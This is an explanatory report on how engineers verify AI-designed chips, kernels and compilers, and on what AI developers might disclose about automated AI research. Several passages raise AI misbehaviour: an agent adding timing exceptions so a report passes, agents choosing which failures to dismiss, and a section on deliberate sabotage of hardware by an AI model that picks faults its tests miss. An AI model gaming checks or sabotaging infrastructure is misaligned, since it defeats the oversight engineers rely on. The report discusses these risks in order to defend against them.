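Models usually write RTL and leave the choice of gates to a synthesis tool, so they have fewer chances to make mistakes. But if 99.99 percent of lines were correct, a million new lines of RTL would still contain about 100 faulty ones. A single faulty line can also affect many gates, since a systolic array can repeat the same cell 65,536 times. Chip teams therefore want checks that cover every case, and test a sample of cases where they can't get such checks.

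### What simulation misses

Simulation can't cover every input. Two 32-bit numbers have 2^64 possible combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

Engineers use coverage to measure how thorough their tests are. Code coverage is the share of the RTL's lines and branches that the tests have exercised. High code coverage is weak evidence that the results are right for all values, since one division exercises every line of a simple divider. Functional coverage is the share of listed situations, such as a full queue or an interrupted instruction, that have come up during testing. It can reach 100 percent without any test of a queue filling in the same cycle that an error arrives, if nobody listed that situation.

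Testing can miss faults in a chip's design. In 1994 users learned that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong because five entries were missing from a lookup table. Intel estimated that the fault affected about one in nine billion random divisions, so a billion random tests would have had only about a one-in-ten chance of finding it.

### An equivalence check on a tiny circuit

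Equivalence checking covers every input without running them all. Take the circuit that works out the carry when adding three bits, a, b and c. The carry is 1 if at least two of them are 1:

original = (a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c)

This needs five gates. Suppose a model proposes a version with four gates and another with only two:

rewrite 1 = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a OR b))

rewrite 2 = a AND (b OR c)

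| a | b | c | Original | Rewrite 1 | Rewrite 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rewrite 2 is smaller and right in seven cases out of eight, and five random tests would miss its fault about half the time.

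A table like this doubles in length with every extra input, so a checking tool handles cases in groups instead. If c is 0, the original and rewrite 1 both reduce to a AND b. If c is 1, both reduce to a OR b. Those two steps cover all eight rows. The tool in effect joins the two circuits' outputs with an XOR gate, which gives 1 only when they differ, and searches for an input that produces a 1. If there is none, the circuits match. Otherwise, the tool reports the input it found, such as a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 for rewrite 2.

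In a larger design, the tool pairs each register in the old version with its counterpart in the new one and compares the logic between registers. A rewrite that moves registers, as Jalapeño's one-cycle multiplier did, breaks the pairing. The engineer then has to state how the two versions line up in time, and the proof gets much harder. Multipliers with different internal structures are also hard to compare, but a computer can check small ones by trying every input. A multiplier for two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible inputs.

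A proof of this kind lets engineers accept a rewrite, such as those OpenAI's models made for AMD, even if they couldn't have written it and can't explain it.

However, some rewrites are correct only under an assumption. For example, a rewrite might drop a bit because a running total never exceeds 1,000. The engineer has to give the checker that limit, since the two circuits differ on larger totals. If a later design feeds the circuit bigger numbers, the circuit will give wrong answers even though the proof was sound.

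Two circuits that produce the same outputs can also differ in what information they leak, which an ordinary equivalence check doesn't test for. A multiplier that finishes early when one input is zero returns the right product, but anyone who can time it learns something about the input. Power use can leak information too. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that read secrets from processors by timing their caches, even though the processors carried out their instructions correctly.

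### Proof against a specification

Engineers can check a design written from scratch by writing assertions, which are properties the design must always satisfy, and using a tool to search for any sequence of inputs that breaks one. For example, an assertion might be that every memory request receives an answer within eight cycles.

The number of states grows quickly here too. A block with 100 one-bit registers has about 10^30 possible states. When a full proof takes too long, engineers may settle for one that covers, say, the first 200 cycles after the chip starts. Such a proof would miss a fault that appears only when a 32-bit counter overflows, which happens after about four seconds on a 1 GHz chip.

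The properties can also be wrong. An assertion that the pipeline stops whenever an error flag goes up will pass if the design never raises the flag. In Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys adds generative AI for chip development with Synopsys.ai Copilot design software*, Synopsys said an early version of its AI assertion writer was 80 percent accurate on syntax and 70 percent on function. The verification tool rejects assertions with syntax errors, but an assertion with the wrong meaning may let a faulty design pass. Newer models surely do better, but someone still has to judge whether each assertion describes what the chip should do.

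A chip design can pass its tests and still be incomplete, as may have happened in OpenAI's processor tests. The Chinese site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 发布芯片设计最新成果* that OpenAI acknowledged that models designing a core from scratch may have left out performance counters and extra instructions that the original cores had. Those features did little for throughput, which the test scored. The designs passed the simulation-based correctness checks because the checks did not require the missing features. OpenAI said that requiring them, limiting the area more tightly and checking timing after physical synthesis would bring the test closer to production work.

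### Timing, power and finished silicon

Before tape-out, static timing analysis adds up the delays along every path between registers and compares each total with the clock period. At 500 MHz, the clock period is 2 nanoseconds, so a path that takes 1.9 has 0.1 to spare. The method needs no test inputs, so it covers paths that simulation never tested.

Engineers also define exceptions, which are paths the tool should ignore because they can never matter. A mistaken exception can hide a real failure, and an agent that has to make a timing report pass could add an exception instead of speeding up the circuit. Reviewers therefore need to read the list of exceptions as carefully as the results. Signal-integrity analysis, which Tom's Hardware lists among the final checks OpenAI used, detects wires that disturb their neighbours.

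Power checks depend on the assumed workload. A matrix unit multiplying mostly zeros uses far less power than one multiplying varied numbers, so an estimate based on the wrong workload can be badly off even if every gate is modelled correctly.

Manufacturing tests feed patterns into each finished chip and compare the outputs with predictions from the netlist. These tests find chips with broken transistors but can't reveal a design mistake, because the predictions contain the same mistake. Engineers look for design mistakes during bring-up, when they run real programs on the first chips.

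Bring-up can test a design over far more cycles than simulation because real chips run so much faster. A simulator running 1,000 cycles a second would need more than 11 days to reproduce one second of work on a 1 GHz chip. OpenAI describes the models' changes to Jalapeño as "silicon proven" during bring-up. Tests on the chip are much better evidence than a simulation, but they cover only what the team ran, and faults that need a rare combination of events can stay hidden for years. Engineers can also see far fewer internal signals on a chip than in a simulator, which makes failures harder to trace.

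### Frostbite's machine-checked specification

Architect Labs tried to provide something to compare designs with by using Frostbite's formal specification, written in a language called ASL, as the common reference. Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite* reports that the instruction set, the simulation model and the RTL all drew on this specification, which also yielded more than 800,000 lines of Lean code for verifying 31 hardware blocks. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

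The agents also built a software model of the whole chip that ran about 200 times as fast as RTL simulation, according to IT之家's *美国初创企业公布 AI 自研 CPU 架构 Frostbite，能效是传统处理器的 4.59 倍*. They proposed 58 optimisations, of which 37 passed all four required stages: a check against the specification, a run on the fast model, implementation as a circuit and a power measurement. Architect Labs thinks this process removes many errors and makes it harder for agents to exploit loopholes in their targets.

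It is a serious answer to part of the problem, because a proof can show that a block matches its specification. But a mistake in the specification passes into the instruction set, the model and the RTL together, so comparing them with one another won't expose it. People would have to find it by reading the specification. They can't realistically read 800,000 lines of Lean, so they would have to concentrate on the statements proved in Lean and the definitions behind them, and trust the translation from ASL.

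The proofs don't cover physical quantities either. The fast model's first power estimates were off by up to nearly 250 percent, and the agents brought the error below 5 percent only by comparing the estimates with simulated measurements of the circuit design.

The design also lets an idle tile take unfinished work from its neighbour, which its human designers never specified. This probably doesn't change the answers, because interaction nets give the same result whatever order the work is done in. But if Frostbite ever ran programs for several customers at once, engineers would want to know whether one customer could learn about another's program from the way work moves between tiles, and a specification that covers only the results would not settle that.

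### When one model writes the design and its tests

Architect Labs went further with Redwood, an AI accelerator for robots and drones. According to a summary of *Redwood* (2026), two architects wrote a high-level specification and an AI system produced everything below it in under two weeks, including the RTL, the test environments and the formal proofs. IT之家 reports that Redwood has so far run only on an FPGA, though that does test its logic on real hardware.

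A specification might require rounding to the nearest whole number but leave out how to round 2.5. A common rule rounds ties to the even number, which gives 2. If the model rounds 2.5 to 3 in the circuit, it may well make the same choice in the test, and the circuit will pass.

In an invented example, a model misreads 20 requirements in a long specification. If an independent tester makes the same mistake on 2 percent of them, an average of 0.4 errors get through. If the model also writes the tests and repeats its misreadings half the time, an average of 10 get through. More tests from the same model would not help much, because they would probably share the misreadings. Tests written by a person or a different model, or comparison with an existing reference such as Spike, would catch more.

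GPT-Synopsys's agents would run the verification tools as well as the design tools, and engineers would see the work once it was ready for review, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*. An equivalence proof is just as valid when an agent starts the tool, but the agent would also choose assumptions, exceptions and perhaps which failures to dismiss. A separate team could guard against bad choices by rerunning the final checks with settings that the agent cannot edit.

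### Small errors in kernels and compilers

Kernels are harder to check exactly than circuits because computers round most numbers, and the order of operations affects the rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. Two correct kernels can therefore give slightly different answers, so engineers have to allow some tolerance.

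An error within the tolerance can still do damage over a long training run. Suppose a kernel stores a model's weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, and one weight equals 1. The next larger number the format can represent is about 1.0078. If a training step should add 0.001, the result rounds back to 1. That 0.1 percent error would pass a test with a 1 percent tolerance, the limit KernelBench first used. After 1,000 such steps the weight should be 2, but it is still 1.

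Training continues without crashing when this happens, and the model keeps improving on its training data, but less than it should. Researchers may blame the model's design or the data. Training teams usually avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the weights in higher precision, but an agent that rewrites a kernel to save memory could remove that copy.

Kernel developers check for such errors in stages. They first compare the new kernel's output with that of a slow, higher-precision reference version, on both ordinary and extreme inputs. They then train a small model once with the old kernel and once with the new one, and compare the results. Results vary by chance, so the team can miss a small loss of quality unless it repeats the runs. After release, engineers can run the old kernel on a small sample of real work and watch for differences, which also catches errors on inputs that no tester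 thought of.

A compiler fault can make a correct kernel give wrong results. In 2025 Anthropic traced some poor answers from its Claude models to a fault in Google's XLA compiler that sometimes caused errors in picking the most likely next tokens. Users had complained about the answers, but the company's evaluations had not caught the problem.

Compiler developers look for faults by compiling the same program with different settings, or for different chips, and comparing the outputs. They can also use a tool to prove that a compiled program matches the original, which is the software counterpart of equivalence checking. A few compilers come with a proof that covers every program they accept, but experts have taken years to write such proofs.

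AI is reducing the time it takes to prove software correct. Slides by Lean (2026) report that Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of the Move language, a component that rejects programs that misuse references to data, in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. The work produced 39,000 lines. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* argues that machine verification becomes necessary once people can't review all the code that AI writes. The argument is strongest for code with exact rules, like a borrow checker. For an attention kernel, someone first has to decide how much numerical error a training run can tolerate, and nobody has a general formula for that.

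### Deliberate sabotage

Faults can also be deliberate, put there by a person or an AI model. Infrastructure is a sensitive place for this because every program on a chip relies on the chip's circuits, and every compiled program relies on its compiler. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, pointed out in 1984 that a tampered compiler can corrupt programs whose source code looks clean. Monitoring software may run on the same chips as the systems it monitors, so a fault in those chips could affect both.

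Ordinary testing is also weaker against sabotage than against accidental faults. An accidental fault has some chance of showing up in random tests, as the Pentium's did, but a saboteur who knows the tests can choose a fault they miss. A small numerical error would look like an ordinary bug, so finding it would not show that it was deliberate.

An equivalence check against trusted RTL doesn't depend on intent, which makes it one of the best defences against a tampered rewrite, as long as the saboteur can't change the reference, the assumptions or the checking tool. Other checks also depend on keeping control out of the designer's hands:

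- A separate team can rerun the checks from a clean copy, with tools from another supplier.
- Testers can choose some tests after the design is final and keep them secret.
- Operators can repeat a sample of calculations on a different kind of chip, with different kernels, and compare the answers.
- Engineers can rebuild a compiler from its source code using an unrelated compiler and compare the results.

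A second AI model can review far more code than people can, but it may miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the code, especially if the same company trained both. A completely new chip is the hardest to check, because a saboteur may have helped write the specification.

TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reports that Ho wants future AI hardware to have kill switches and better ways for operators to see what the system is doing. Both would help people respond to a fault that testing missed. But if AI models help design the circuits for a kill switch, people will have to check those circuits independently, because the switch may have to stop the same models.

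## What should developers disclose, and to whom?

Companies decide for themselves how much to reveal about AI's role in designing their chips and kernels. Nvidia, for example, published a count of AI-designed circuits for Hopper but not for Blackwell. Before asking companies for more information, a government would have to decide what it hoped to learn.

### Why the AI-designed share might matter

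If AI designs a rising share of the chips used to train new AI, that could be a warning that AI progress has begun to speed itself up. Toner and colleagues include better hardware in their definition of AI research and development in a workshop report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They worry that research could speed up enormously inside a few companies, with little visible effect until the resulting systems came into use.

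The AI-designed share of deployed compute is a poor measure of how far the world depends on designs that few people understand. A multiplier rewritten by AI, with an equivalence proof, counts toward the share but adds hardly any such dependence. An agent-written kernel that nobody had read would be far more worrying if it ran on a tenth of the world's chips, but it would not count toward the share because it is software.

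Competition authorities have a different reason to care, because a company that trains models and designs its own chips can use its best model, perhaps an unreleased one, to fit the chip and kernels to its own workloads and keep the whole saving. A company that rents Nvidia GPUs gets the same hardware as its competitors. Google trains models, designs TPUs and runs its own data centers, and OpenAI is moving the same way with Jalapeño. Anthropic has a chip team too, according to a list of criticisms that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

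The savings from designing a chip grow with a company's size, but the design cost does not. Suppose a chip costs $400 million to develop and makes computing 20 percent cheaper. A company that spends $10 billion a year on compute saves $2 billion in the first year. One that spends $1 billion saves $200 million a year and needs two years to break even, and by then better chips are on sale. If AI cut the development cost to $150 million, the smaller company would come out ahead within a year.

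AI design could therefore either weaken or strengthen the largest companies' advantage, depending on who can use the models. OpenAI used its models to work on AMD's GPUs, which its rivals can buy. The largest companies' advantage is more likely to grow if they keep their best models to themselves. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warns that a growing gap between internal and public models could concentrate economic power in one company. An authority worried about this would learn more from the size of that gap than from the AI-designed share.

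### The case for watching capability instead

A simpler view is that only the finished model matters, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous whether people or AI designed the chips it runs on.

Events in 2026 support this view. In the nine months to September, the share of compute in chips with a documented AI contribution fell by almost half, while Anthropic's models, according to METR, improved about twice as fast as before. Anyone relying on that share for warning would have missed the speed-up. New chips also reach customers too slowly to provide an early warning.

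Outsiders can only test the models they can access. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could claim that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of its unreleased models rule out that explanation.

Test scores also don't show why progress has sped up. If extra spending is the cause, progress will slow when the spending does, but if AI is the cause, progress may keep accelerating. Outsiders need to know how companies do their research to tell which it is. Today, the share of compute from AI-designed chips helps little with this. Records of how AI changed kernels and other software would help more, because software changes within weeks.

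### Where company thresholds draw the line

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy with a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. All three cover kernel writing, as part of the engineering that supports research, but it is less clear whether they cover chip design.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement alongside biological and cyber risks. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. The Critical level requires either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or a lasting speed-up that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the Critical level it also requires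 safeguards during development.

A model could write most of a chip's RTL without approaching either level, since chip design counts only if the better chips make new models arrive sooner. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a model has reached a level. According to the critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outside evaluator had examined for the GPT‑5.5 system card.

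Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet its threshold. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if AI capabilities improve at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. For the second, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

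In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold gain in one year. If AI-written kernels made all of a company's computing 29 percent more efficient, the most generous reading of OpenAI's GPT‑OSS results, they would supply about 12 percent of the extra growth on a logarithmic scale (log 1.29 / log 9).

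Anthropic's policy does not mention hardware, and chip engineers are not among the staff whom the models would have to replace. It also lists increased compute among the causes that do not count as automation. But if AI designed a chip that gave Anthropic more compute, that compute would itself result from automation. Anthropic would have to decide how to count it, because the policy's wording supports either answer.

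On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, and in November it reported that it had met the threshold.

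Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the news came out in a document meant for investors. In the filing, Anthropic did not identify the future models or state how much acceleration it expects from them or when. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts but could not publish them. By contrast, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities and announced this the next day.

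The definition of AI research now has practical consequences. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That delay would hardly affect a chip project that lasts almost two years, but if kernel work counts as AI research, a team that rewrites its kernels every two weeks would lose a whole round of improvements.

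The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels for AI research. A model reaches one if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the other if it could do all the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI, at similar cost. The engineers who design TPUs may or may not count as such a team, which matters more at Google than at most companies because AI has helped lay out several generations of its chips.

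### What the law requires

The EU and US rules that Toner et al. and Fist et al. describe apply to AI models and the risks they pose. None of them requires a company to report that AI designed a chip or kernel.

Developers can use a Code of Practice to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of serious risk, but Toner and colleagues find that neither it nor California's SB 53 does much to reveal how automated that research has become. They add that the Act might not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

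OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how the company meets both sets of rules. The framework has risk tiers for cyber offence, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, but none for self-improvement, which remains in the voluntary Preparedness Framework.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internal models. SB 53 also requires them to send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. Fist and colleagues note that neither law requires anything specific to automated research. The federal government privately collected some information in 2024 under the Defense Production Act, which lets it compel companies to help with national security. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalized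 it.

Bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require periodic confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to covering design work, because it would require a report when an internal model, "when unprompted", shows that it can materially accelerate or automate the development of advanced AI. The "unprompted" condition would exclude nearly everything OpenAI's models did for Jalapeño, because engineers had asked for that work.

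### Two proposals

Toner et al. and Fist et al. agree on much of what companies should measure. They differ mainly on how much should be public and how much the law should require.

| | CSET workshop report | Institute for Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier AI companies | Frontier AI companies and industry bodies |
| What | R&D spending and staffing, tasks given to AI, the gap between internal and public models, the pace of progress | Similar measures, plus training methods, risk management, incidents and the documents that set out how models should behave |
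| To whom | Possibly details to government and a summary to the public | Mostly the public, with the most sensitive details for government only |
| Voluntary or required | Left open | Voluntary for research trends; required for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents on model behaviour |
| How often | No schedule | No schedule for trends; 72 hours for incidents under a bill it supports |
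| Hardware | Benchmarks of chip design | Benchmarks of chip design and manufacturing |

Both proposals treat chip design as a test of what models can do, and neither covers what AI contributed to the chips that companies have installed. Neither is aimed at chip suppliers, even though Nvidia designed about two-thirds of the compute in use. Finding the AI-designed share would require asking the chip designers, and then asking cloud companies about kernels.

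The lack of a schedule matters more for software than for hardware. A chip's design is fixed once the factory starts making it, so one report can stay accurate for years, but a report on kernels could be out of date in a month.

### What disclosure costs

The usual objection to disclosure is that it would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

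Fist and colleagues think such concerns are manageable. They argue that leading companies in the US and China probably know most of the general technical facts already, and that the public interest in how far each company has automated its research outweighs the commercial cost. They make an exception for new breakthroughs that companies outside the US lack.

How much a hardware disclosure gives away depends largely on its level of detail. OpenAI has published how much smaller and faster one of Jalapeño's multipliers became. Rivals now know that such gains are possible, which has some value, but they still have to find the circuit. Publishing the RTL or the prompts would give away far more.

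A legal duty to disclose can also reduce how much governments learn. Some workshop participants with government experience told Toner and colleagues that AI companies willingly share information informally. Under strict requirements, company lawyers would have more say over what to share, and the law might keep requiring measures that no longer mattered.

The hardest problem is keeping companies from gaming their disclosures, because they have reasons both to overstate and to understate automation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI, a plan that could attract investors and alarm a regulator. If companies report only a single percentage, they can easily game it by choosing whichever definition of "AI-designed" suits the reader.

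### A minimal report

A short report could avoid the percentage by asking for facts that an outsider could later check:

- What did AI change, and how much of the chip's area or the software's running time does the change affect?
- Who approved it, and did they review the design itself, a proof or only a summary?
- How did the company verify it, against what reference, and who ran the checks?

The chip's designer would file the report when the chip first shipped and again after a major revision. Large operators would report every six months on the kernels that take up most of their chips' time. Anthropic already publishes its risk reports at least that often. The public would get a page of answers, and a government body such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would get the details of the checks. Those details should stay private, because a list of the blocks that lack a proof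 would help a saboteur.

OpenAI has published more than most companies about Jalapeño and its work for AMD, so these are a fair test of the form.

| Question | Jalapeño's circuits | AMD's GPU blocks |
|---|---|---|
| What AI changed | Arithmetic logic, with about 13 percent less standard-cell area in the vector unit and 10 percent in the matrix unit | SystemVerilog code for several blocks, with gains of up to 14 percent |
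| Still missing | The two units' share of the chip | Which blocks, the average gain, and whether it was in power, speed or area |
| Who approved it | OpenAI's engineers guided the models | AMD accepted some rewrites for manufacture |
| Still missing | Who signed off on the changes and what they reviewed | The same, and how many rewrites AMD rejected |
| How they verified it | Standard sign-off software, then tests on finished chips | Checks with Synopsys' tools that each block behaved as before |
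| Still missing | How they compared the one-cycle multiplier with the slower original | Whether AMD's engineers reran the checks independently |

Both accounts are strongest on what AI changed, which is also the best advertisement for the models, and weakest on approval. AMD and OpenAI could fill that gap without revealing anything about a circuit, for example by publishing a rejection count, as Architect Labs did for Frostbite.

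A company could still fill in the form misleadingly, by naming an approver who signed without reading or by describing an agent's work as that of an ordinary design tool. Occasional inspections would make both riskier, and inspectors would probably have records to check. Anthropic, for example, plans to log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems. The form would also miss a supplier's part in the work unless the designer had to include it, as OpenAI would have to include Broadcom's.

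Outsiders would probably learn more from Nvidia's account of what AI changed in its chip design than from any other company's, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips supply so much of the compute in use.
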